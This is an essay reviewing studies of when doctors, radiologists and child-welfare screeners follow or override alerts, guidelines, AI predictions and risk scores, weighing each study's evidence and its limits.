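The average quality of overrides matters less to patients than whether doctors heed the few alerts that could save a life. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied about 16,000 alerts for high-priority interactions and found that doctors overrode 95.7 per cent of them. The hospital had earlier classed a small group of these interactions as "hard stops", alerts that doctors can't bypass, but its new system let doctors bypass them. Doctors overrode 193 of these alerts (87 per cent), and reviewers judged only one of those overrides appropriate.

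For the other high-priority interactions, reviewers judged 69 per cent of a sample of overrides appropriate. The study's overall figure of 45 per cent gives too much weight to the most severe interactions, because the researchers reviewed every override of those alerts but only a small sample of the rest. Weighting each kind of override by how often it occurred raises the overall figure to about 68 per cent.

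The one-in-193 result may be a little harsh. Reviewers used criteria that the researchers had set in advance, and if those criteria forbid a combination, hardly any reason for prescribing it will pass. Even so, patients who received the drugs were harmed after 9.4 per cent of inappropriate overrides and 4.3 per cent of appropriate ones, so the reviewers' judgements did reflect real risk.

"Very severe" alerts can be much less reliable elsewhere. At the teaching hospital where one pair of blood thinners caused half of these alerts, doctors overrode 88 per cent of the 38,409 alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases, and doctors accepted 79 per cent of those recommendations. But if the pharmacists had reviewed all of the nearly 34,000 overrides and recommended changes at the same rate, they would have recommended roughly 1,100.

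An override rate is almost useless for finding severe alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed. The doctors whom Edrees and colleagues studied wrongly dismissed 192 of the most severe alerts. If they had heeded all 192, their override rate would have fallen only from 95.7 to 94.5 per cent.

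## Doctors who depart from diagnostic and treatment advice

Doctors who dismiss a medication alert are usually right, because most alerts are false alarms. Diagnostic and treatment advice is a harder test of their judgement, because the advice can be better than what most doctors would decide alone. Studies of this advice often find that doctors know something the tool or guideline leaves out but weigh it badly. The evidence that they weigh it badly depends heavily on how researchers decide what the right answer was.

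### Radiologists and a second reading by software

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 labelled X-rays, gives a probability for each of several abnormalities, such as airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood). It makes no recommendation, so the radiologists could not override it in the strict sense, but the experiment shows how far they moved towards its predictions and whether this helped.

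Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether she also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI uses. The history can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. For example, an opacity in a patient with a persistent cough is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough it could be blood, which makes cancer more likely. For each abnormality, the radiologist used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

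Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The repeat readings show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when she sees the AI's estimate.

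Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests only when a radiologist finds the X-ray worrying, so the missing-outcome problem arises here too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai read every case along with the patient's history. They measured accuracy as agreement with these experts, counting an abnormality as present if the average probability the five gave it was above 50 per cent.

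The main analysis covers airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The radiologists' decisions matched the experts' assessment in 73 per cent of cases. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85 per cent of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's estimate would have done so 88 per cent of the time.

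When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and those predictions shrank by 18 per cent. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, because losses on some patients cancelled out gains on others, and they took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy when it was close to zero, meaning the AI was confident the abnormality was absent, but reduced accuracy when it was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate and those who were confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

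The same radiologists rejected good advice from the AI and accepted poor advice. When the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, its prediction alone was more accurate than the radiologists' estimates after they had seen it. When the prediction was uncertain, seeing it made their estimates less accurate.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues use an equation to describe how a radiologist revises her estimate:

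log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. For someone who combined everything correctly, b and d would both be 1. The researchers estimate 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and gave their own evidence nearly full weight.

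This is algorithm aversion, although nothing suggests the radiologists had lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail. Before starting, they studied 50 examples of its output and read how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. Only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Giving good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit, but it can't by itself explain why some readings got worse, because even a small adjustment in the right direction improves a reading.

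The researchers trace the harm to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though both assessments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40 per cent chance of an opacity, while the AI gives 30 per cent. Because 30 per cent is twice the usual rate, she treats it as further evidence of an opacity and, with the estimated weights, raises her estimate to about 47 per cent. But the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow, and if it usually gives much more than 30 per cent when such a shadow is a real opacity, she should have lowered her estimate.

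Agarwal and colleagues grouped the repeat readings by how this double counting would affect the estimate. Error here is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
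| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. Still, 48 per cent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

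#### What the clinical history added

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists also had useful information that the AI's prediction didn't capture. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher estimates to those who had the abnormality. In the 2026 version of the experiment, the AI's effect was about the same with the history as without it. This doesn't support Angelova and colleagues' summary of a 2023 version, which was that AI predictions help only if doctors also have the history.

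The 4 per cent figure may overstate the value of the patient's history. The five experts had read it too, so a radiologist who read the same notes would tend to agree with them more, even where the notes misled everyone. The benchmark may also understate the AI's accuracy, because it counts the AI as wrong whenever it detects something that all five experts missed. The results still held when the researchers changed how they combined the experts' opinions, when they kept only clear-cut cases, and when they based the benchmark on the other participants instead of the experts, though that benchmark also consisted of radiologists' opinions.

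The researchers then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, the best policy seldom assigned cases to a radiologist with the AI. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, radiologists would take part in only 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they would work without the AI. Many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training could change the best policy.

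The radiologists did about as well as those who had originally read the same X-rays, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. This suggests that they were not careless, even though none of their readings affected a patient's care. A more serious limitation is that the AI only classified images and gave no reasons. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI.

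### Whom to treat with warfarin

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke about fivefold. The blood thinner warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. From 2006, guidelines used the CHADS2 score to identify patients at high risk of a stroke. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke, but it leaves out the risk of bleeding.

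Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, searched doctors' notes for each doctor's first mention of the guidelines. Doctors followed the guidelines more closely from then on, but still departed from them often. To test whether these departures were justified, the researchers used eight randomised trials to estimate how much the benefit of treatment varies between kinds of patient. Departures make sense if a doctor withholds warfarin from patients it would help little. Most departures had no such justification, and the researchers estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24 per cent more strokes. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2021 version of the paper as finding that many doctors did no better than random.

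Warfarin also causes bleeding, so fewer strokes do not necessarily mean better health. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides by the same team, returns to this problem and takes a very different view of the doctors. The data cover about 112,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in the US veterans' health system. These patients had about a 5 per cent risk of bleeding without treatment, compared with 2.7 per cent for patients in the trials. Patients who stood to gain more from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding (a correlation of about 0.4).

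The trials can't show whether warfarin raises the risk of bleeding more in people who were already likely to bleed. The estimated relationship is positive, but its standard error is larger than the estimate. An invented example shows why this matters. Warfarin would cut an older patient's chance of a stroke by 6 percentage points and a younger patient's by 3. Without it, the older patient has a 10 per cent chance of a serious bleed and the younger one 2 per cent. On average, warfarin adds 3 points to the chance of a bleed, which the example assumes is as bad as a stroke.

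| Percentage points | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in stroke risk | 6 | 3 |
| Extra bleeding, if equal for everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Net benefit | 3 | 0 |
| Extra bleeding, if proportional to existing risk | 5 | 1 |
| Net benefit | 1 | 2 |

A doctor who treats the younger patient and not the older one has made a mistake if treatment causes the same amount of extra bleeding in everyone, but has chosen well if the extra bleeding is proportional to existing risk. In the real data, how doctors compare with the CHADS2 score also depends on how extra bleeding varies between patients. None of the doctors do better than the score if extra bleeding is unrelated to the benefit of treatment, but more than 90 per cent do if it is proportional to existing risk, in which case following the score can be worse than treating patients at random.

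Doctors seem to consider bleeding risk when they prescribe, so they are using relevant information that the score ignores. Whether they use it well depends on a medical fact that nobody has measured precisely. The 2020 conclusion was about differences in benefit that the trials could measure, which did not include extra bleeding.

Even on the more favourable assumption, similar patients had very different chances of treatment depending on which doctor they saw. Chan's abstract of the same research, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors as a group are to treat them works better than strictly following the guidelines. An individual doctor's departures from the guideline reflect both shared knowledge and noise, and pooling many doctors' decisions keeps the knowledge while averaging out some of the noise.

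### Doctors as patients

How doctors treat themselves and their families can also help show whether departures from guidelines reflect knowledge. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, used Swedish administrative records to study 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4 per cent of the time. Among doctors and their close relatives, the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups.

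This counts against the view that patients ignore guidelines mainly out of ignorance or confusion, since doctors understand the advice better than most people and have every reason to want good care for their children and parents. Angelova and colleagues suggest that doctors follow guidelines less "perhaps because of greater expertise or knowledge". A working-paper version by Finkelstein and colleagues offers some support: the gap was larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation, as we would expect if doctors know which advice matters least and skip it.

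But people who dislike taking pills would also skip the least important ones first. Doctors may be overconfident about managing their own illnesses, or may treat relatives informally and monitor them less closely. They may also differ from other patients in ways the records don't show. The 3.8 points measure whether patients followed the advice, so evidence that doctors know better would have to come from the patients' health outcomes.

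The gap is also small compared with the overall rate of non-adherence. Patients without a doctor in the family departed from the guidelines 45.6 per cent of the time, and having one raised that rate by about a twelfth. The study is good evidence that informed people often reject medical guidelines, but it does little to show that they are right to do so.

### Whom to test for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used data on actual health outcomes. They built an algorithm that predicts a patient's probability of a heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match its predictions. The doctors had not seen these predictions, so the mismatches were not overrides, but the mismatches could still reflect information the algorithm lacked, such as how ill a patient looked.

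Separating information from error requires different methods for tested and untested patients. Suppose 2 per cent of a group of low-risk patients are having a heart attack, and doctors test a tenth of the group. If the doctors chose those patients because of a real warning sign, they should find heart attacks in well over 2 per cent of them. If the rate is only about 2 per cent, whatever prompted the tests was not informative. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested patients who were predictably at low risk and who did not benefit from testing.

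Researchers can't know what a test would have shown in untested patients, so they look at what happened to those patients later. If doctors had good reason to think that a patient with a high predicted risk was safe, the patient should do well without the test. Bad outcomes among such patients suggest that doctors missed something, but they are not conclusive. A doctor may have decided not to test a very frail patient because he could not have survived the treatment, and his death soon afterwards would then look like the doctor's mistake.

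Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. A frail patient is about as likely to arrive during one shift as another. If high-risk patients do better on shifts that test more, the other shifts must be leaving out people who need the test. If low-risk patients do no better on those shifts, the extra tests are wasted on them. They report finding both over-testing and under-testing. The comparison assumes that shifts which test more don't also provide better care in other ways.

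A difference in threshold can't explain why doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A doctor who is very afraid of missing a heart attack will test too many people, and so will one whose hospital earns money from each test, but neither has a reason to leave out the patients at highest risk. Doctors who make both errors are ranking patients badly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer offer what they call suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to features that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. That would make it easy to miss a patient whose heart attack causes no chest pain.

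This is the clearest case of medical error in these studies, because calling it an error doesn't depend on other doctors' opinions or on an unmeasured side effect. Showing doctors the algorithm's prediction might not fix the error, however. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw predictions more accurate than their own, and on average this didn't help them.

### A language model that checks each visit

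Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. Penda in effect chose them at random within each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics.

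AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge. After a red warning she can keep her decision or change it, and if she changes it, the program checks again. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check of any part of the visit was red. This measure is close to an override rate for the program's most serious warnings.

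In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings ended only slightly fewer visits in red than clinicians who couldn't. Penda could compare the groups because the program also ran invisibly for the second one, much as court staff in Dane County calculated scores that the judge never saw. Penda's reviewers thought the red warnings were generally good, which suggests clinicians were rejecting a lot of correct advice.

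Many of these rejections had little to do with clinical judgement. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. The program was also slow at first, and Penda had found in testing that clinicians were reluctant to take back a plan they had just explained to a patient. In other cases, clinicians had good reason to ignore the advice, because it called for tests that the clinic couldn't do or details that Penda's staff don't routinely collect. Penda rewrote its instructions to the model to reduce such requests.

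It then coached clinicians to keep their notes up to date during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the program, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. These rates fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at all also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent over the study, perhaps because clinicians had learnt to avoid the mistakes that caused the warnings.

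To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 per cent of visits and treatment errors from roughly 55 to 48 per cent, so the raters still found something seriously wrong with the treatment in nearly half of visits with the program.

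The effect grew after the coaching started, which suggests that many of the earlier rejections were mistakes. If clinicians had mostly been ignoring warnings for good reasons, pressing them to comply should have made their decisions worse or left them unchanged. But only clinicians with the program received the coaching, which may have improved their work in other ways, such as by making them write notes during the visit.

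The study's greatest weakness may be that the raters saw only the records. A clinician who responds to a warning by writing a fuller note will look better even if she treats the patient the same way. Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32 per cent, and the quality of the note matters a great deal there. Among patients who answered a follow-up call about a week later, 3.8 per cent of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are authors.

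The study has much less evidence on clinicians who accept wrong advice. Penda found no case in its safety reports where the program's advice actively caused harm. Its staff had also checked 100 visits with an earlier version and judged none of the responses unsafe. But a safety report depends on somebody noticing harm to a patient, and an unnecessary test or a slightly worse drug may never lead to a report. To measure how often clinicians catch the program's errors, researchers would have to deliberately give some clinicians wrong advice, which is easier to justify with written cases than with patients.

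## Child-welfare screeners who depart from a risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed wrong risk scores to child-welfare screeners, the staff who decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect their agency will investigate. No researcher could have done this deliberately to see whether screeners would notice. American agencies receive about four million reports a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, and investigate roughly half. Statecraft, a policy newsletter, gives the example of an agency that receives about 15,000 reports a year, or some 40 a day.

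A screener decides from the caller's account and the family's record, often in only a few minutes. If she wrongly dismisses a report, a child may go on being abused. If she wrongly accepts one, an investigator will question a family that has done nothing wrong, and the agency will have less time for other families.

### What the score leaves out

Several counties give screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 based on a family's past. Grimon and Mills describe one such tool in *Better Together*, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county (not the hiring experiment of the same name). The tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It uses several hundred facts about the household, mostly its earlier dealings with child protection. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5 per cent, 15 means 14 per cent, and 20 means 48 per cent. When the agency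 later removed one child and not another, the tool had predicted a higher risk for the removed child about 76 per cent of the time.

The text of new reports never reaches the state servers that run the tool, so a caller's description of a bruise can't change the score. Screeners therefore have information in every case that the score leaves out, and by law some of it decides whether they investigate. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and they should not investigate a family with a long record if what the caller describes isn't legally abuse or neglect.

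The Colorado tool also makes no recommendation, so its users can't override it in the strict sense. Allegheny County's tool comes closer to making one. One of its models predicts removal from home, and the other predicts another report about the child. The tool displays the highest score that any child in the household gets from either model. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the report for investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

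### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The county introduced its tool in August 2016 and later found that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zero. For example, the tool could score a family with three earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the corrected records to compare them with the scores screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

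The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports in which the screener saw a score and could choose whether to investigate. Among families with the same displayed score, the share that screeners investigated differed depending on whether the score was right or wrong, so screeners were not simply following it.

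| What the screener saw | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Flag for investigation | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Flag for investigation | Flag was a mistake | 57% |

Among families who should have had a flag, screeners also investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Many of these families needed help. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, and to 15 per cent of the rest.

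The evidence that screeners caught scores that were too high is much weaker. Except at the highest scores, they investigated overrated families about as often as correctly rated ones with the same displayed score. A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), had only 41 cases with a mistaken flag. If the first analysis had a similar number, the 57 per cent in the table has a standard error of about 8 points, and the gap between it and 66 per cent could easily be chance.

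The follow-up also found tentative evidence of automation bias. After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, and that these investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a mistaken flag could make screeners more likely to investigate, but by less than a correct one would.

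#### Correcting an error and improving on a correct score

The screeners had the family's record open in another system, so they could see the earlier reports that the tool had missed. When they investigated a family with a wrongly low score, they were making a corrective override, probably based at least some of the time on facts the tool was supposed to use. Software faults are common, so this is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't show that screeners improve on a correctly calculated score. They dismissed about a third of all flagged reports, and the study can't show whether those dismissals were wise.

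A screener who never looked at the score would also pass the researchers' test, because her decisions would depend only on the call and the record. Some evidence suggests that the tool did influence decisions. Among families who would have qualified for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards, with a sharp jump in the first month. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But in the follow-up, screeners investigated such families equally often whether or not the flag had appeared, so the flag itself may not have caused the rise. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool's introduction may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

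The fault mostly affected families with longer records, because a query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero. Among families with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for those whose displayed score had been too low. Once investigated, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. These families were apparently in more trouble than the corrected score suggested, which would explain part of the gap between 60 and 30 per cent. The screeners still deserve some credit for recognising this when the displayed score indicated lower risk.

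The missing-outcome problem also limits the study. The agency decides on services only after an investigation, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed families needed them. Many of the screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people who start work with a score on the screen may be less practised at reading the raw records, and so less likely to notice when the score is wrong.

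### A trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills tested whether a correctly working score helps, and they measured harm with hospital records instead of the agency's own decisions. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out the caller's allegations, looked up the family's history and discussed the case until they agreed. For a random half of households, they could also look up the score. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again, so the score stayed hidden for the control group throughout the trial, except for 80 children whose scores became available because their family structure had changed.

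Teams did not have to consult the tool, but their notes record a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available. They may have consulted it more often, since a team could look at the score and forget to write it down.

The researchers built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that earlier studies had linked to maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that proper care could have prevented. They counted visits starting 30 days after the report to exclude check-ups prompted by the investigation. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

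Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise (p = 0.068). About 0.6 per cent of children in the tool group were in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample for harm, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group, a difference of roughly 20 children.

This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of extreme cases. All six outcomes moved in the right direction, though none was significant on its own at the 5 per cent level. When the researchers counted the visits in any of the six categories, the reduction was 13 per cent (p = 0.10). One check supports the main result. A temporary fault stopped the team from seeing the scores of 11 per cent of the children in the tool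 group, and those children did no better than the control group.

#### Better choices that ignored the ranking

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the tool, and the tool barely changed the share at any score. Neither more investigations nor a greater focus on high-scoring children therefore explains the result. An earlier draft of the paper reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and have since dropped those cases.

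Instead, the teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The researchers first looked at the children whose reports the teams dismissed. Randomisation made the groups with and without the tool alike at the start, and dismissed children received no investigation in either. If dismissed children in the tool group later had fewer harmful hospital visits, the teams must have sent investigators to more of the children in danger. The harm index for dismissed children in the tool group was 0.06 standard deviations lower, a borderline significant difference.

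Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children whom teams investigated with access to the score, and on 6 per cent of those investigated without it. Among children with scores of 16 or more, access to the score also led teams to investigate more of those who had recently been in hospital, even though the teams couldn't see hospital records.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report meant given that history. If a family has years of reports about a messy home, a new report about a violent boyfriend needs a different response from another report about the mess. When the score was available, the teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate".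 Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

This explanation fits the results, but the notes offer only modest support for it. A model that used the notes to predict whether a team had access to the score did only slightly better than chance (0.55, where guessing gives 0.5). The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have helped, because it would have reminded people to think about the family's past.

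#### Would the tool have done better alone?

The county could not legally let the tool decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They based this estimate on the control group, where teams had decided without the tool.

| Team's actual decision | Tool's decision | Outcome the researchers used |
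|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What happened |
| Dismiss | Dismiss | What happened |
| Investigate | Dismiss | What happened, assuming that dismissal would have done no harm |
| Dismiss | Investigate | What happened, minus an assumed benefit from an investigation |

The assumption in the third row favours the tool, because some of those children would presumably have come to harm without an investigation. The benefit in the fourth row is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. Even with the favourable assumption, the tool alone did slightly worse than teams with access to the score unless an investigation reduced harm by a full standard deviation, about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. But the difference could have been due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and tool together "would outperform" automation is therefore too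 strong, though the comparison gives no reason to think the tool should have decided alone.

The children with a score of 20 provide a more direct test of overrides. If we treat that score as a recommendation to investigate, dismissing the report is a lenient override. Among children with this score whose reports the teams dismissed, the harm index was later nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above in the tool group. Teams dismissed about as many of these reports with the tool as without it, but the tool apparently helped them choose which ones they could safely dismiss. The p-value for the difference is 0.07, so it needs confirmation in a larger trial. If the difference is real, requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 might have prevented a lot of harm when they didn't have the tool, but very little when they did.

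### When decisions move towards the score

Staff in Northampton County responded more directly to a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny saw the score next to the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no sign of wider racial gaps.

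In Colorado the score seems to have helped teams notice things it didn't measure, while supervisors in Northampton seem to have used it to decide where to direct the agency's help. The difference may come partly from the decisions they were making. Colorado teams were deciding whether to send an investigator, and the law often settled this based on the new allegation. Northampton supervisors were deciding how closely to look at a case, where a family's history can matter more.

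The fall in later reports matters more than the rise in placements and services, which are not benefits in themselves. But the fall is hard to interpret, because some of it could result from the extra placements: a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that raised concern. Reports are also a noisy measure of harm. In Colorado, access to the score had no significant effect on the number of new reports, even though the children had fewer hospital visits related to harm.

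#### Small effects that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Teams there had an hour to discuss up to four reports, or about 15 minutes for each. From December 2021, a technical limitation meant the score could appear in morning meetings but not afternoon meetings. The researchers used this difference to estimate the tool's effect.

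In the study, teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the low-risk families they did accept to a gentler form of assessment. The fully adjusted estimates imply that using the tool reduced investigations by about 9 percentage points for low- and medium-risk families and by 2 to 4 points for the rest. The effects were concentrated in the first months, even though teams seemed to consult the score more often over time. Teams may have learned from the score or stopped taking it seriously.

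The study is less informative than its size suggests. It has about 130,000 observations, each a child named in a report, but the main estimates use only 6,845. The abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, which would cancel out any lasting difference between the two sessions. But the researchers admit in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch, which that method requires.

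The morning and afternoon sessions handled different cases. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, so a simple comparison would suggest that the score increased investigations. The reported reduction depends on which cases the researchers included and what they adjusted for. The study is stronger evidence that the tool had no large effect than that it had a specific small one.

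Haim and Vaithianathan also found that teams were more likely to investigate when a small increase in risk changed the colour on the screen from orange to red. The county had not told them that red meant "investigate", but they may have read it that way, much as Albright's bail judges responded to an explicit recommendation. The other colour changes did not increase investigations, and the one at the lowest risk threshold seemed to reduce them.

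#### Attention to extreme scores

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They found that the workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is sensible, since a middling summary of family history gives a team little reason to change its mind. It also fits the Northampton results, where decisions changed mainly for the children at highest risk. In such an agency, an override rate averaged over all scores would mostly count cases in which nobody had considered the score.

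*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, argues that screeners who are short of time default to the tool and put less effort into analysing cases. After agencies adopted such tools, they did not investigate more families, but the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. If screeners had become better at finding children in danger, that share should have risen.

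A falling confirmation rate is weak evidence of deference, however, because it doesn't show whether individual decisions followed the score. The rate could also fall for administrative reasons. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, only the more formal type of investigation has to end in a finding on whether maltreatment occurred, so an agency that sends more families to the less formal type may confirm fewer cases even if it chooses them just as carefully. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found a much smaller fall, of about 1 per cent, in 121 counties that used tools during investigations. That fall was concentrated among children at relatively low risk. The Colorado teams also worked quickly, but they plainly did not defer to the score.

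### Predicting what the agency will do

These tools mostly predict what an agency or a court will do, such as removing a child from home. Removal is a sign of serious danger, but it also depends on who reported the family, whether anyone investigated and how cautious the caseworker was. If officials treated some families too harshly in the past, a tool trained on their decisions may give similar families high scores today. Officials who see those scores may then remove more of those families' children, which would make the predictions look accurate.

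Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score predicted removals better than the screeners' decisions did, and suggest that a rule based on it might perform better. But the designers built the score to predict removal, whereas screeners have to decide whether the new report justifies a visit, so the comparison again has the problem of omitted payoffs. The score did reflect real danger as well as the agency's habits, since the Colorado data show that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits for injuries and other harm.

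To decide whom to investigate, a screener needs to know how much a visit would reduce each child's risk of harm, which even a perfect prediction of that risk does not measure. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, but investigators have already visited the family twice this year and a third visit would lower the risk only to 38 per cent. Another child has a 15 per cent chance, and a first visit would lower it to 5 per cent. A screener with time for one visit will prevent more harm by choosing the second child, although this choice would count as a mistake in a tally of overrides. In the Colorado county, 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year.

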